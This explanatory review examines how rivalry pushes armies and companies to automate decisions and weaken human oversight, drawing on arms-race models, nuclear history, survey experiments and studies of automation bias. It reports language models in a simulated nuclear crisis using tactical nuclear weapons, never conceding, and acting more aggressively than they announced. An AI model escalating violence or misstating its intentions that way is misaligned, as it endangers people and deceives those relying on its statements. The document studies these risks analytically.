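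The argument is much weaker if the weapons are unreliable. If accidents lower the army's payoff from delegating by an extra 4, whatever the rival does, the threshold rises from 14% to 71%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the decision to delegate depends on whether commanders fear the enemy's machines more than their own.

"When Speed Kills" (2019), an article by the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, focuses on how autonomous weapons may act faster and reduce human control over choices on the battlefield (GovAI, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*). According to *Article Review 137* (Grauer, 2020), Horowitz concluded that states are uncertain about how well such weapons work and how far their rivals have got, which could start an arms race if fear of rivals outweighs officers' unease about unproven systems. He thought this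 unlikely in the short term but was less sure about the long term.

Altmann and Sauer were more pessimistic. They expected other states to follow quickly once a leading state deployed autonomous weapons, because many of the parts are commercial products and software is easy to copy or steal. They noted that the number of countries developing armed, remotely controlled drones rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. That increase is evidence that the hardware spreads, but not that rivalry caused the spread or that those countries stopped requiring human approval.

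A promise to keep people in charge is very hard to verify, so it would not remove the suspicion. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be a single checkbox on a screen. An inspector could not see it from outside, no state would let a rival examine its weapons' software, and an army could change the setting back minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer propose recording the data that passes between each weapon and its operators, so that investigators could later check who or what had made a disputed attack. Such records might expose a violation afterwards but would not reassure an army during a crisis.

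Rivals can also respond to automation by buying more arms while their officers keep every decision they had before. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* argues that software that finds targets faster will push other states to buy more missiles, launchers and decoys. The pressure would be greatest on states with small nuclear arsenals. The article acknowledges that there is no evidence that targeting software caused the US Navy's request for far more Tomahawk missiles after the war with Iran.

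### When machines react to machines

Delegation by both sides could also make a war more likely to start by accident. Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons increase crisis instability, the pressure each side may feel in a crisis to attack before the other does. If two swarms of these weapons are close together and one mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, it may fire to avoid being destroyed. If the other swarm fires back, the two states are fighting before either government has decided to. Neither side could test for this beforehand without knowing how the other's weapons would react.

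Altmann and Sauer recall that during the Cold War, sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident both produced false warnings of nuclear attack. Each time, people double-checked and found the mistake. They had time to do so because a ballistic missile took between 10 and 30 minutes to arrive. An attack by a swarm would leave them much less time.

Keeping people involved may not be enough. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law distinguishes escalation between machines from the danger that commanders under time pressure will increasingly defer to what a machine recommends. This deference could be a problem even for an army that avoids escalation between machines.

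Uncertainty may also restrain both sides. According to Grauer's summary of "When Speed Kills", the speed of autonomous weapons could reward whoever strikes first, but a leader might hesitate because the weapons could fail or because no one knows how the enemy's machines are programmed to respond. This restraint would weaken as leaders became more confident in their own weapons, even if that confidence was unjustified.

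The usual analogy for runaway escalation is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed within minutes. High-speed automated trading played an essential part. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) puts the loss in market value at hundreds of billions of dollars. "Circuit breakers", which suspend trading when prices move too sharply, prevented further damage. Altmann and Sauer also give a smaller example from 2011, in which two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million, although nobody had programmed either system to reach that price.

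War lacks the safeguard that worked in 2010, because no one can order two enemy armies to pause the way an authority can halt all trading on a stock exchange. An army also cannot undo an attack that killed people, whereas traders can sometimes recover money lost in an error.

In other respects, the analogy exaggerates the danger. Trading programs interact all day because a market brings them together, while rival swarms meet only if commanders send them near each other. A program can place thousands of orders in a second, but drones must fly to their targets and carry limited ammunition. Two swarms might destroy each other in seconds, but a larger war would still require governments to send more forces, and they could decide not to. Cyberattacks are more like trading because they happen inside computers and do not have to wait for anything to move.

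### Slower organisations lose

The argument from selection has three premises: organisations differ in how many decisions they leave to people, those that leave fewer perform better, and the better performers survive or are imitated. If these hold, human decisions would gradually disappear, even if nobody planned it, feared a rival or understood what was happening.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a general version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expected competition to push companies and militaries to give AI agents roles that people used to fill. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this shift could harm people. States and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and they would need less of both as machines replaced people.

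The second premise is the most disputed. An article in War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, challenges the common belief that people and machines together outperform either alone. It argues that AI-enabled kill chains will require fast, complex decisions in conditions people handle poorly, so relying on people will make the system perform worse. If that is right, an army that insists on having people approve each step will lose much of the benefit of the systems it bought.

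But an army can fight at high speed without removing people from every decision. Annett, writing at the US National Defense University, agrees in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026) that the pace of operations now exceeds what unaided people can follow. She recommends shifting human authority as conditions change, so that people approve decisions that could escalate a conflict and supervise machines where speed matters more. Competition might favour armies that do this well over armies that automate the most. Scharre makes a point similar to Rodriguez's, that in past military revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology mattered more than having it first.

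Unreliable machines can also lose battles, so competition may favour armies that keep a human check on them. Horowitz argues that militaries want systems that work, and that a system with large safety flaws does not work.

Armies, like customers, learn little about rare failures from ordinary use. If removing a human check sped up every operation but caused a disaster in one out of 1,000, about 90% of the armies that removed it would complete their first 100 operations faster and without a disaster. Other armies might copy them, even if the harm from one disaster would outweigh all the benefits of the extra speed.

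How quickly any of this happens depends on how often organisations face a real test. A company can lose customers every week, but armies seldom fight. Scharre told Rodriguez that what works on the battlefield will ultimately decide how militaries change, and that they tend to be conservative partly because they don't know what works until there is a war. An army could therefore automate too much or too little for decades. War also tests the whole organisation at once, so an army with slow approvals but plenty of shells might beat a faster one, and observers could easily draw the wrong lesson.

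### Nuclear forces

The weaker of two nuclear rivals may be under more pressure to automate its forces. Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state with many well-hidden submarines can wait to see whether a warning is real, while a state with a few missiles at known sites may expect to lose them within minutes.

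Weak states have other reasons to automate. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government that fears a coup might automate to leave control with a few trusted people. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz points out that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory, so leaders might worry about losing a conventional war before they could decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. They think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

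The main precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, which was meant to ensure retaliation if an American attack killed the leadership. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of them, the system used sensors to detect signs of a nuclear attack, then tried to contact the General Staff. If no one answered, it automatically passed launch authority to lower-level officers, so the launch itself apparently still required a person.

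A system like this could make leaders more patient. If they know that retaliation will follow even if they die, they have less reason to launch at the first warning. The danger is that the sensors could wrongly detect an attack when communications have failed for some other reason.

One state's conventional weapons might prompt another to automate its nuclear forces. Drones and sensors linked by AI could help an attacker track the missile trucks and submarines that weaker states rely on for retaliation. Horowitz doubts that such tracking would work well enough to disarm anyone. An attacker would have to track every truck across a large country and hit them all before they moved. Underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and the sea is very large. But Rendall and colleagues observe that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

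Commanders have strong reasons to refuse automation. Leaders generally want to keep control over whether a conflict escalates, and above all over nuclear weapons. They also face what Horowitz and colleagues call the "always-never dilemma", in which nuclear weapons must always be ready to launch on a valid order and must never launch without one. Automation might make the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder. This risk would be hard to rule out, because engineers have no large set of real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system and would have to use simulated ones.

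The best-known false alarm happened in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported, with the highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. A system that launched automatically on such a warning would have started a nuclear war.

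Yet better automation might have helped Petrov. Horowitz argues that software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. If a missile takes 10 minutes to arrive, detecting it after one minute instead of three would leave nine minutes for the decision instead of seven. But if a state trusts the software so much that it removes the officers who check for errors, it will lose the protection that Petrov provided.

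Most nuclear states have so far emphasised human control, and in 2022 the United States committed to keeping a person in the loop for critical nuclear decisions. Russia is a partial exception. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an unmanned underwater vehicle that would carry a large nuclear weapon, although analysts disagree about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment.

Horowitz concedes there is too little evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely. He expects the answer to change over time, because people tend to overestimate a new technology at first and may later trust it too little. If so, an insecure state that automates early would be taking the risk when people are most likely to be overconfident.

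### Whether automation deters

Some strategists think that automated weapons could prevent wars. An automated defence that reacts at once, and keeps working when its commanders are dead or out of contact, makes a surprise attack less attractive. Scharre adds in his interview with Rodriguez that AI may help states see an enemy gathering its forces, which would make surprise harder.

Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to tempt states to attack first, because the weapons keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, can be cheap, and can overwhelm a defence by arriving in swarms from many directions. Deterrence also requires the enemy to know how strong its opponent is. Scharre notes that a state can count its rival's tanks and aircraft but cannot easily tell whose swarming software is better. Both sides might then expect to win.

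The case for deterrence is clearest with nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want the United States to have its own dead-hand system to deter a nuclear attack by ensuring fast retaliation, even if the attack targeted the country's leaders.

A threat to use nuclear weapons first is hard to believe when carrying it out would bring destruction on the state that made it. Automation might also make such a threat more believable, because a machine set to launch automatically would do so even if the state's leader were reluctant.

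Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to test whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more effective. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that the launch would be automatic, and others that people would control it. When it was automatic, the public was about 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. Members of parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. The researchers suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about what a machine would do.

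The threat in this survey protected an invasion, so a mechanism that might deter an attack could also help an aggressor. The effects were modest, and no respondent was making a decision in a real crisis. Respondents also had no reason to doubt that the automated system existed, because its existence was part of the scenario. A real government would have to convince its rivals without showing them the software, and it would have an incentive to bluff. A successful bluff would give it the advantage of an automated threat while its leaders kept full control of the weapons. A rival that believed the bluff might automate its own forces in response.

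## Experiments on choices made under rivalry

Researchers can put people or AI models in a competition, change one feature of it, and record what they choose. These experiments test the formal models' assumption that competitors respond to incentives as the theory predicts. However, the setting is artificial, because the participants are not running real companies or commanding real armies.

### A race between two imaginary companies

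In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a formal model of an AI race into a game for people. They recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each participant ran an imaginary company. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last.

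The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Choosing Unsafe also earned a company 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever its rival chose. But at the end, the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of ten had a 36% chance of losing everything.

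The researchers' formulas give these average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum of 10%, a player earns more by being Unsafe against either kind of rival. At 60% and 90%, both players do best if both are Safe, but a player whose rival is always Unsafe earns more by being Unsafe too.

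Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of maximum risk.

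They chose it more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum was 10%. But the researchers added that condition later, after people did not behave as their original model predicted, and the mix of participants was different. About 69% were South African, compared with 23% at a maximum of 60% and 43% at 90%. In a regression that controls for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the difference is not statistically significant.

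The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This search was exploratory, so some of the patterns it found may be due to chance. The best-supported finding is that participants copied their rivals. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round multiplies a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A participant who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. This estimate applies to participants who had just chosen Safe themselves and were about level with their rival.

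The effect is smaller in the type of regression that the researchers preregistered, where the coefficient is 0.282 (p = 0.057). This multiplies the odds by 1.3 and falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level. That regression allows each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, which may absorb some of the similarity between partners. But the researchers matched partners at random, so the similarity may itself have come from copying. Copying also makes financial sense at the two higher levels of risk, so it need not reflect fear or habit.

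The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players have chosen Safe, being ahead significantly reduces Unsafe choices in a regression that includes each participant's first move (p = 0.048) but not in one that leaves it out (p = 0.113). In that situation, each step of lead cuts the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in the first regression. After a player has chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the combined coefficients imply that players who are further ahead are slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

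A larger problem for the claim about competition is that every participant had a rival, every race had the same prize, and no pair shared the prize regardless of who was ahead. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the Unsafe choices competition caused. Some people might have chosen Unsafe without a rival because it paid more in each round. Researchers could measure the difference by varying the size of the prize or removing the rival from some games.

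The rules also protected the loser from setbacks, whereas a real company that releases a badly tested product can have an accident even if it comes second. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind, faces no risk of a setback, and keeps about 17 points on average. Choosing Unsafe from the start would earn 7.

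### Language models in the same race

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the same game if researchers describe it to them in text. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the people in the original experiment. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 also chose Unsafe less often than people, at 22% and 33%.

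The models also responded differently to danger. The table shows how often players chose Unsafe at each maximum risk, with people's first moves left out:

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

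Claude Opus 5's choices varied most with the risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Each model percentage in the table comes from only 20 players in ten races, so small differences mean little.

GPT-5.4-nano's average in the table is similar to people's, but it reached that average in a different way. In a statistical model that predicted each player's next move, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found people in all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. If several competing companies relied on the same model for such decisions, they might all take the same risk at once or all hold back.

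Instructions had a far larger effect than any of the rivals' moves. The researchers told models how their company's executive felt about risk, and changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A company that delegated such a decision to a model could therefore make the model's choice much safer or more reckless by changing a sentence in its instructions.

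Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, the closest either study comes to varying the amount of competition. Risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16% of decisions with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition.

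It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in an older, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story used to present the game: under the same rules and payoffs, it never chose Unsafe in one version and chose it about a third of the time in another. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but the researchers did not test them on this.

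### Public support when a rival has the weapons

Competition could also affect automation through public opinion, if voters who would otherwise reject a weapon accept it because another country is building it. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, a majority of the Americans surveyed opposed "killer robots", including a majority of military personnel (Carpenter 2016, *How not to measure the public conscience*).

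Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked a version of Carpenter's question in different contexts. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of a lecture by Horowitz in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, reports that people were more supportive if they heard that the weapons would protect American forces or that others were developing them. Carpenter objected to this way of measuring the public's conscience. They disagree partly over what to measure, since a person can dislike a weapon in general and still want it when an enemy has one.

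Later surveys found a similar change. The think tank Brookings asked adult internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare, and in 2025 the polling company Gallup asked Americans about developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Both then asked what respondents would think if other countries were doing so.

| Survey | Situation | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | No mention of adversaries | 30% | 39% |
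| Brookings | Adversaries are already developing them | 45% | 25% |
| Gallup | No mention of other nations going first | 39% | 48% |
| Gallup | Other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% |

Support rose by 15 points in one survey and 14 in the other, although the surveys used different wording and took place years apart. In Gallup's poll of 3,128 adults, support rose from a minority to a majority when a rival was involved. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that strong support also rose, by 13 points to 25%. Still, most people did not change their minds. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, about three quarters of those who would support the weapons in response to a rival already supported them without one.

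These results are good evidence that mentioning a rival changes what people say, but weaker evidence of what they would accept in practice. Respondents face no consequences for either answer, and anyone who answers both questions in a row can see that the second is meant to give a reason for building the weapons. Giving each person only one version, chosen at random, would avoid this second problem. The questions are also about developing autonomous weapons, not letting them attack without approval. A person could want their country to build them as a precaution and still want an officer to authorise every strike.

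Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a survey experiment that Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risks of targeting, such as attacks on the wrong target, and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risks had similar effects across the four countries, but the type of opponent had no significant effect. This fits the idea that people respond more to the weapons a rival is building than to who the rival is, but the experiment did not test that idea because it did not vary the enemy's weapons.

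Soldiers may respond differently from the public, since they would have to rely on the machines. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, found that American service members questioned the merits of human-machine teaming even in a hypothetical war against an enemy of almost equal strength. Their trust depended on the machines' technical specifications, perceived effectiveness, and regulatory oversight. But the survey measured trust, and an officer might support buying a system they distrust if a rival has one.

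### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

In a crisis game, players act as governments and respond to each other over several turns. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear states, with no human players. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

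In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own move, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, without informing the opponent that it was unintended.

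The models often used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield: Claude in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. Opponents reduced the level of violence after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from minimal ones to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them.

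The announcements were also poor guides to what followed. In the middle range of the scale, where conventional conflict turns into nuclear conflict, Claude acted more aggressively than it had announced in 70% of cases. Its opponents had a record of its earlier moves but did not adjust. This matters for attempts to restrain rivals through promises, because a model that follows through on minor promises may not do so when the stakes rise.

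Behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. In one of these, it acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini expected a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a wide nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

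The models completed the same steps in every turn, so this is not evidence that having less time to think makes machines aggressive. The deadline meant that a losing side would soon lose for good. Payne notes that because the deadline was part of the scenario, its effect is hard to separate fully from the rest of the story. Still, tests of a model in open-ended games could have missed how it would behave when it was about to lose.

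How often the models used nuclear weapons is weak evidence of how often a government would. The scenarios gave them strong reasons to escalate. In some, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a risk-taking personality. The models also had nothing to lose, while a real president would be risking millions of lives, including their own. A game without real stakes can't be used to estimate the probability of a war, but it can show that changing the rules changes how players behave, or reveal a danger nobody had thought of.

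Comparing people and models in the same scenario removes some of these problems, because neither faces real consequences. Payne describes a 2024 comparison in which Lamparth and colleagues gave a crisis between the United States and China to language models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models also didn't properly account for differences between opponents. Replacing a person with a model could therefore change a decision even if the rival and the time available stayed the same.

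Neither experiment tested whether competition would persuade a government to replace human decision-makers with models. In Payne's games the models were already in charge, and no person could reject their choices. A government is more likely to use a model as an adviser, and a president could ignore an aggressive recommendation. But the recommendation might also make an attack seem more reasonable to the president than it otherwise would.

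## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

Most real plans for AI, unlike Payne's nuclear games, include a person who can overrule the machine, so oversight depends on how well that person does the job. Researchers were studying this long before the current competition in AI. They have found that people usually do better with a machine's help than alone, but get worse at stepping in as the machine takes over more of their work.

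### What the operator loses

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued from earlier studies, not a new experiment, that automation makes industrial plant operators and pilots worse at watching the machine and at taking over when it fails. Designers often automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, but still expect the operator to do both.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. After years of watching a machine, a former expert may perform like a novice. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, and the task then requires more skill than usual.

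The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time to do so and must act on very little information.

In experiments on vigilance, even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

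Bainbridge called supervising a machine "an impossible task" if a company installed it because it makes better and faster decisions than a person. The operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge worried that the systems of the time depended on their skills, which later operators would not have. An army that replaces pilots with software could have the same problem. Its first supervisors would be former pilots, so a good record in the early years would be weak evidence of how well their successors could take over from the software.

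### More automation and harder recoveries

Later experiments measured some of these effects. Researchers pooled 18 of them, each comparing at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as controlling a process or directing aircraft. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means that it always worsened.

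| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and make breakdowns worse. The evidence on awareness is less consistent, since four of the eleven experiments found no effect and two found an improvement. The researchers found no level of automation low enough to bring the benefits without any drawbacks.

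The trade-off seemed sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. For the drone in the first section, this is the difference between software that labels a shape as a tank and software that picks which tank to hit. In six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. One possible reason is that people who choose an action themselves keep better track of the situation. But the second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, so it is weak evidence that this change is especially dangerous.

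Because breakdowns are rare, competition could reward the improvement in routine work long before it punishes the loss of skill.

### Following wrong advice

A supervisor can also fail while the machine is still running, through automation bias: relying too much on its advice or its silence.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice in a military task. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or to an enemy, based on features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

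In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still being tested. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so an adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than one described as still being tested.

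How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better at judging when to rely on it.

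But these percentages combine changes that followed right advice with changes that followed wrong advice, so someone who changes answers more often is not necessarily more biased. The drop among the highest scorers also comes from relatively few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The participants also did little better than chance in the practice rounds, averaging 53% when guessing would give 50%. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Taking advice is sensible for someone who would otherwise be guessing.

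People changed their answers after AI advice more often in harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers made rounds harder both by allowing less time and by hiding more of the aircraft, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public changed their answer to follow it. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes toward AI and background in AI.

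The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described extensive testing of the adviser. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more careful, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove this. West Point selects its students, and only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey. They took it in 2025, three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Once the researchers accounted for the other factors, they also found no detectable effect of a person's background in AI on following wrong advice, which gives reason to doubt that knowing more about AI explains the gap.

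People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is hard to interpret because the researchers probably included people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it. They count 1,592 rounds, but with 702 people, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be only about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind.

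A deadly example from outside the laboratory occurred in 1988, when the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and substituted their own judgement.

### When the supervisor makes the result worse

If a person and a machine together do no better than the machine would alone, a rival could gain by removing the person.

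*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did alone and how well they did together. In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The table gives the average differences, expressed in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results are spread). A positive number means the combination did better.

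| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI together, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person and AI together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better on average with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that this pattern is not limited to older AI. The second row is less certain for generative AI, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis measured the AI by itself. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers for that analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

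The average in the 2024 analysis combines very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people working alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

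The type of task matters too. Combinations did worse than the better of the two by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options. They did better by 0.19 when people created something such as a text or an image, although this gain is not statistically significant on its own. Approving or rejecting a target is a choice between fixed options, so it is the kind of task in which combinations have done worse.

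These results support the War Room article's doubts about combining people and machines. Where the AI is better than its supervisor, an army or company could often raise its average accuracy by removing the supervisor. But average accuracy gives little weight to a rare disaster that a person might prevent. An army or company may also have legal or ethical reasons to require a person, and in that case it is more useful to compare the person and AI together with a person working alone.

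### Less time for each decision

Competition could weaken oversight by giving each reviewer more to check, even if no reviewers are removed. In an invented example, a system is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer approves or rejects each item it produces. The reviewer catches half of the errors when spending 60 seconds on each item, but only a tenth when spending 10 seconds.

| In one hour | 60 seconds per item | 10 seconds per item |
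|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 60 | 360 |
| Errors among them | 6 | 36 |
| Errors caught | 3 | about 4 |
| Errors that pass | 3 | about 32 |
| Errors that pass, as a share of items reviewed | 5% | 9% |

The faster reviewer handles six times as many items but lets through almost eleven times as many errors. Without a reviewer, 36 errors would pass instead of 32. The organisation could truthfully claim that a person approved every item, although that person would stop only one error in ten.

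The faster pace may still be profitable. If the reviewer never rejects a correct item, going faster produces 270 more correct items an hour and about 29 more accepted errors. If rejected errors also cost nothing, the faster pace is profitable unless an accepted error costs more than about nine times what a correct item is worth. An organisation will underestimate that cost if other people bear most of it. Competition can make the faster pace more attractive by raising the value of each extra correct item.

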